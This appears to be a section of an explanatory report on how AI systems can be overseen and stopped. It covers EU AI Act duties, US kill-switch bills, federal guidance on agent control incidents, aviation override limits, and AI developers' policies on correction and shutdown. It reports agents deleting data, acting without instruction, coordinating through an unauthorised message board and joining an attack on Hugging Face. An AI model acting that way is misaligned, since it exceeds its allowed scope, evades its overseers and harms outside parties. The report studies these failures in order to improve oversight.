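Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

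The stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which requires more than cutting off the model. Cutting off Kiro after its deletion but before its rebuild, for example, would not have been enough. However, the article sets no time limit for stopping, and several duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore argue about how quickly the stop must work and how much control it has to supply.

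The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because someone who knows how to stop a system may be afraid to do so without a manager's permission.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities are treated separately. An agent that sorts email or writes code is not in a listed area just because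 it can delete things, so Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenClaw or Replit.

The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to specify what compliance involves. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), regulators will presume that a provider who follows the official standards has met the corresponding duties. The standards may therefore matter more in practice than the wording of the article.

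ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, treats controllability as the property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in an AI system. It covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. These questions resemble those Degani and colleagues asked about autopilots. Organisations can adopt the specification voluntarily, but doing so does not bring the legal presumption that the European standards will.

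### The American bills and guidance

The United States has no equivalent law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

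The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing, run by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

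Covered incidents include interference with a lawful order to shut down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This category requires no malfunction and no minimum amount of damage. A system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context" could qualify, so a case like PocketOS might be covered. But the published text does not define "operator", so it is unclear whether a small customer such as PocketOS would count as one.

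A more obvious gap is that the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. That breach began in such a test. It also involved an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

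John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. In September 2026 Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The objection has less force against the House bill because its cost and revenue thresholds are high, but a large model may still be built into many smaller products. The House bill would require the department to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move their customers to a backup or an earlier version.

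IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should shut down AI embedded in business software. Neither can fully do this alone. The vendor can cut off the model but may not know what the customer's agent is in the middle of doing. Revoking the agent's passwords and access to tools is within the customer's control, but doesn't stop the same model from running elsewhere.

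On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies published guidance containing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the civilian agency responsible for cybersecurity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance's title uses "super intelligence" for AI because of a recent executive order on official terminology.

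The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. As with the House bill's loss-of-control category, no malfunction is required. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, withdrawing any credentials the agent obtained and preserving the evidence. Before restarting, the company should confirm that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that its new controls would have caught the incident.

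The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes by hiding instructions in what the agent reads, because the agencies count such actions as instructed. This helps separate an agent's own misbehaviour from a conventional attack, but the difference hardly matters to an operator trying to stop a deletion.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that NIST's guidance is written mainly for the companies running the tests. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Outsiders cannot stop an agent they do not operate, and may not learn what it did for months; OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. He has an interest in the subject because his company sells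 security services, but the guidance does name AI companies as its main audience. It also asks them to notify affected parties.

In May 2026 CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in four other countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a separate guide for organisations that only use agents. It recommends starting with well-defined, low-risk tasks. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the guide calls human oversight one of the "essential prerequisites".

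### How anyone could check compliance

Some of these rules come with a test, but others state only the result the regulator wants. The tests below are practical ways to check compliance with each rule, though the rules do not prescribe all of them.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Status in December 2026 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US autopilot rule | Airliner manufacturers | In force | Measure the force needed to override, and count the mode errors of pilots new to the design |
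| UN Regulation 157 | Carmakers | In force where countries apply it | On a track, steer against the system, then ignore a takeover request |
| UN Regulation 171 | Carmakers | In force where countries apply it | Let a driver look away and time the warnings |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Plant wrong outputs and count how many the overseers catch, then stop the system mid-task and inspect what is left |
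| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary | Compare the states the system can enter with those its controller can see |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | Bill in committee | Order an unannounced shutdown and look for copies still running |
| October guidance | Companies training or testing agents | Voluntary | Replay an earlier incident against the new controls |

Inspectors can test a stop control without studying people, but to test oversight they have to study the overseers. A provider could satisfy an Article 14 checklist with a clearly labelled button and an hour's training, and the overseers might still miss most errors. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is a better model for an inspection because it measured how many dangerous actions people refused.

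Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations should run the drill with agents working as a team. In the July tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and some 700 joined the attack, so stopping one of them would have achieved little.

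### Hard limits and soft limits

Every rule so far gives someone a way to override the machine, but Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far a pilot's authority should extend. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers impose hard limits that prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or raising the nose far enough to stall. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. When the bank passes about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

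The best argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot use the aircraft's full safe performance. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and hold it there, and the limit keeps the aircraft from stalling. Without that protection, they would have seconds to judge, while badly frightened, how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling, which is the part of the job that people do worst under stress.

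The best argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew recovered, but the pull-out subjected the aircraft to about five times the force of gravity and damaged its tail. The aircraft had no computers to enforce such limits, and a hard limit of 2.5 times the force of gravity might have kept the crew from pulling out in time. Supporters of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll. Both points are plausible, and one accident is not enough to show which matters more.

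False sensor readings are a more serious problem for hard limits. In 2014 two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao froze in position. The computers calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down, although the pilot was pulling back on the stick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew kept it level by holding the stick back and, after consulting engineers on the ground, switched off one of the units supplying the false data, which disabled the stall protection. Crews can therefore override even Airbus's hard limits, but this crew had to work out how to do so during the flight.

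An operator can override a soft limit only as far as the controls allow. Boeing is known for leaving the pilot in charge, but the most natural way to resist MCAS on the 737 MAX, pulling back on the column, did not stop it.

Airbus's accident statistics show that the newest generation of airliners, which have flight envelope protection, lose control far less often than older ones. That generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the limits, as well as Airbus's own aircraft. The figures therefore support having limits, but are little evidence of whether pilots should be able to override them.

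### What AI developers write about authority

AI developers also set limits that their customers cannot remove. These mostly restrict what the model will do for anyone, whereas an Airbus limit restricts what the pilot can make the aircraft do. If the model refuses a task, a business can still switch it off or do the task another way.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the two companies want their models to behave. Both distinguish between the company that trained the model, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. The terms are easy to confuse because Anthropic calls the deploying business the "operator" and OpenAI calls it the "developer".

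OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* treats instructions as normally the best evidence of what people want, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The 2025 version explicitly ranked instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the deploying business, then the user. A later instruction replaced an earlier one of the same rank, so a user's "stop" cancelled that user's earlier request. Text in a tool's output had no authority by default. Under those rules, a model could properly ignore Munirathinam's stop notice in a command's output, but not the same notice in the conversation.

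The 2025 version also barred models from pursuing aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. It required an agent working on its own for a long time to have an agreed scope, including a time or condition at which it had to stop until someone authorised more work. This helps an operator who hasn't noticed a problem, because the work ends unless someone renews it. A specialist quoted by IT Brew recommends passwords that expire after a set time, which would have a similar effect without relying on the model to comply.

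In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine its overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being switched off. If its overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic attributes this to its legal responsibility for the model and does not claim to be wiser than its customers. It asks Claude to put this kind of safety above its own ethical judgement because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing. Carey made much the same argument about robots with a programming error.

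Conflicts between a business and its users are less clear-cut. The constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against the users it is serving. For example, Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with so that they can seek help elsewhere. Suppose a shop has told an agent to complete every order, and a customer types "stop" halfway through. A simple ranking would put the shop's instruction first, so the agent has to judge whether the shop would want customers to be able to cancel. If the shop's software had a cancel button, the agent would not have to make that judgement.

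The case for fixed limits is that a deploying business may be careless or malicious, and only the developer is in a position to restrain it. But the business knows its own work, and a limit set for everyone will sometimes block a legitimate job, such as a security team's test of its own network. These documents state what the companies intend. The tests of models' deference show how far behaviour can depart from an instruction, and a company can rewrite its document whenever it likes, as OpenAI did.

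### Responsibility without the means to intervene

Putting a person in charge also gives others someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, though, protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies ask of them. Requiring it anyway can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the agency that chose the system to the employee overseeing it. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

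In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the woman supervising the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers. The company had given her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier.

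Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that it puts the duties on organisations. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to give the people who oversee the system enough training, authority and support. An employer who has one person approve thousands of requests a week, with only seconds to check each, could be in breach even if that person clicked "approve" on the request that caused the damage. Article 14 also mentions people's tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

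The reply is correct about the text, but the text requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of that tendency, and awareness is a weak remedy. Drivers on the test track hit the object in their lane even after reminders to supervise. Green proposes requiring an agency to show that oversight works before relying on it. If European regulators interpreted "effectively overseen" that way, a provider would need results from trials with real overseers. A company whose overseers had missed most of the errors planted in those trials would have little basis for blaming one of them for missing a real error.
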